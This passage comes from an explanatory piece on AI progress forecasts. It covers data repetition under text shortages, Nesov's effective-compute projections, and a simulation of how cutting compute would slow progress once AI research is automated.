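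Developers who run short of text can repeat it or build a larger model than they otherwise would. One experiment found that about five repetitions are nearly as useful as new text, and that up to 15 still help somewhat. Nesov's 2031 model would go through its data 3.9 times, which is within the range where repetition is nearly as useful as new text. A commenter objected that very large collections already contain many explanations of the same ideas, so repeating them might help less than it did in the small experiment. Epoch AI thinks developers can overcome the shortage with synthetic data and with images, audio and video.

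Nesov estimates that with the shortage included, effective compute grows about 20-fold from the 2026 models to the 2028 models. He expects the gain from 2028 to 2031 to be about 1.5 times smaller on a logarithmic scale and to take three years instead of two. Yearly progress from pretraining would then fall by slightly more than half, even though spending in his projection keeps rising.

### AI that does the research

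All these estimates could be too low if AI systems took over much of the work of improving AI. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* predicts substantial automation of AI research once time horizons reach tens of hours, which would shorten the time to a one-month horizon. Whitfill and colleagues exclude one version of this by assuming that only compute limits progress in methods. In their model, extra researchers, human or AI, cannot speed up that progress without more chips.

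*How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* estimates how much losing compute would slow AI progress, using a modified version of the AI Futures Model, a simulation of AI progress that includes automated research. If a company lost 90 percent of the compute it uses for training, experiments and AI researchers, its progress would be about six times slower than if its compute stayed frozen at the original level, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8. The slowdown is less than tenfold because research effort falls by less than compute does. It is larger than the fall in research effort because a company with fewer chips needs better methods to reach the same capability, and each further improvement is then harder to find. If the cut comes two years before AI can automate programming, the median slowdown is about fivefold.

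If spending levelled off, a company would keep its existing compute, but that compute would grow by a factor of 1.4 a year instead of 3.55. After two and a half years, the company would have only a tenth of the compute it would have had at the faster rate. The simulation therefore suggests that a company with automated research would still depend on chips. Automation might help more by bringing in enough revenue to pay for larger systems, which would keep spending from levelling off.

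In Nesov's later projection, compute growth slows with the models of 2030. If that is right, and progress takes another two or three years to slow visibly, AI companies would have until about 2032 or 2033 to automate their research.
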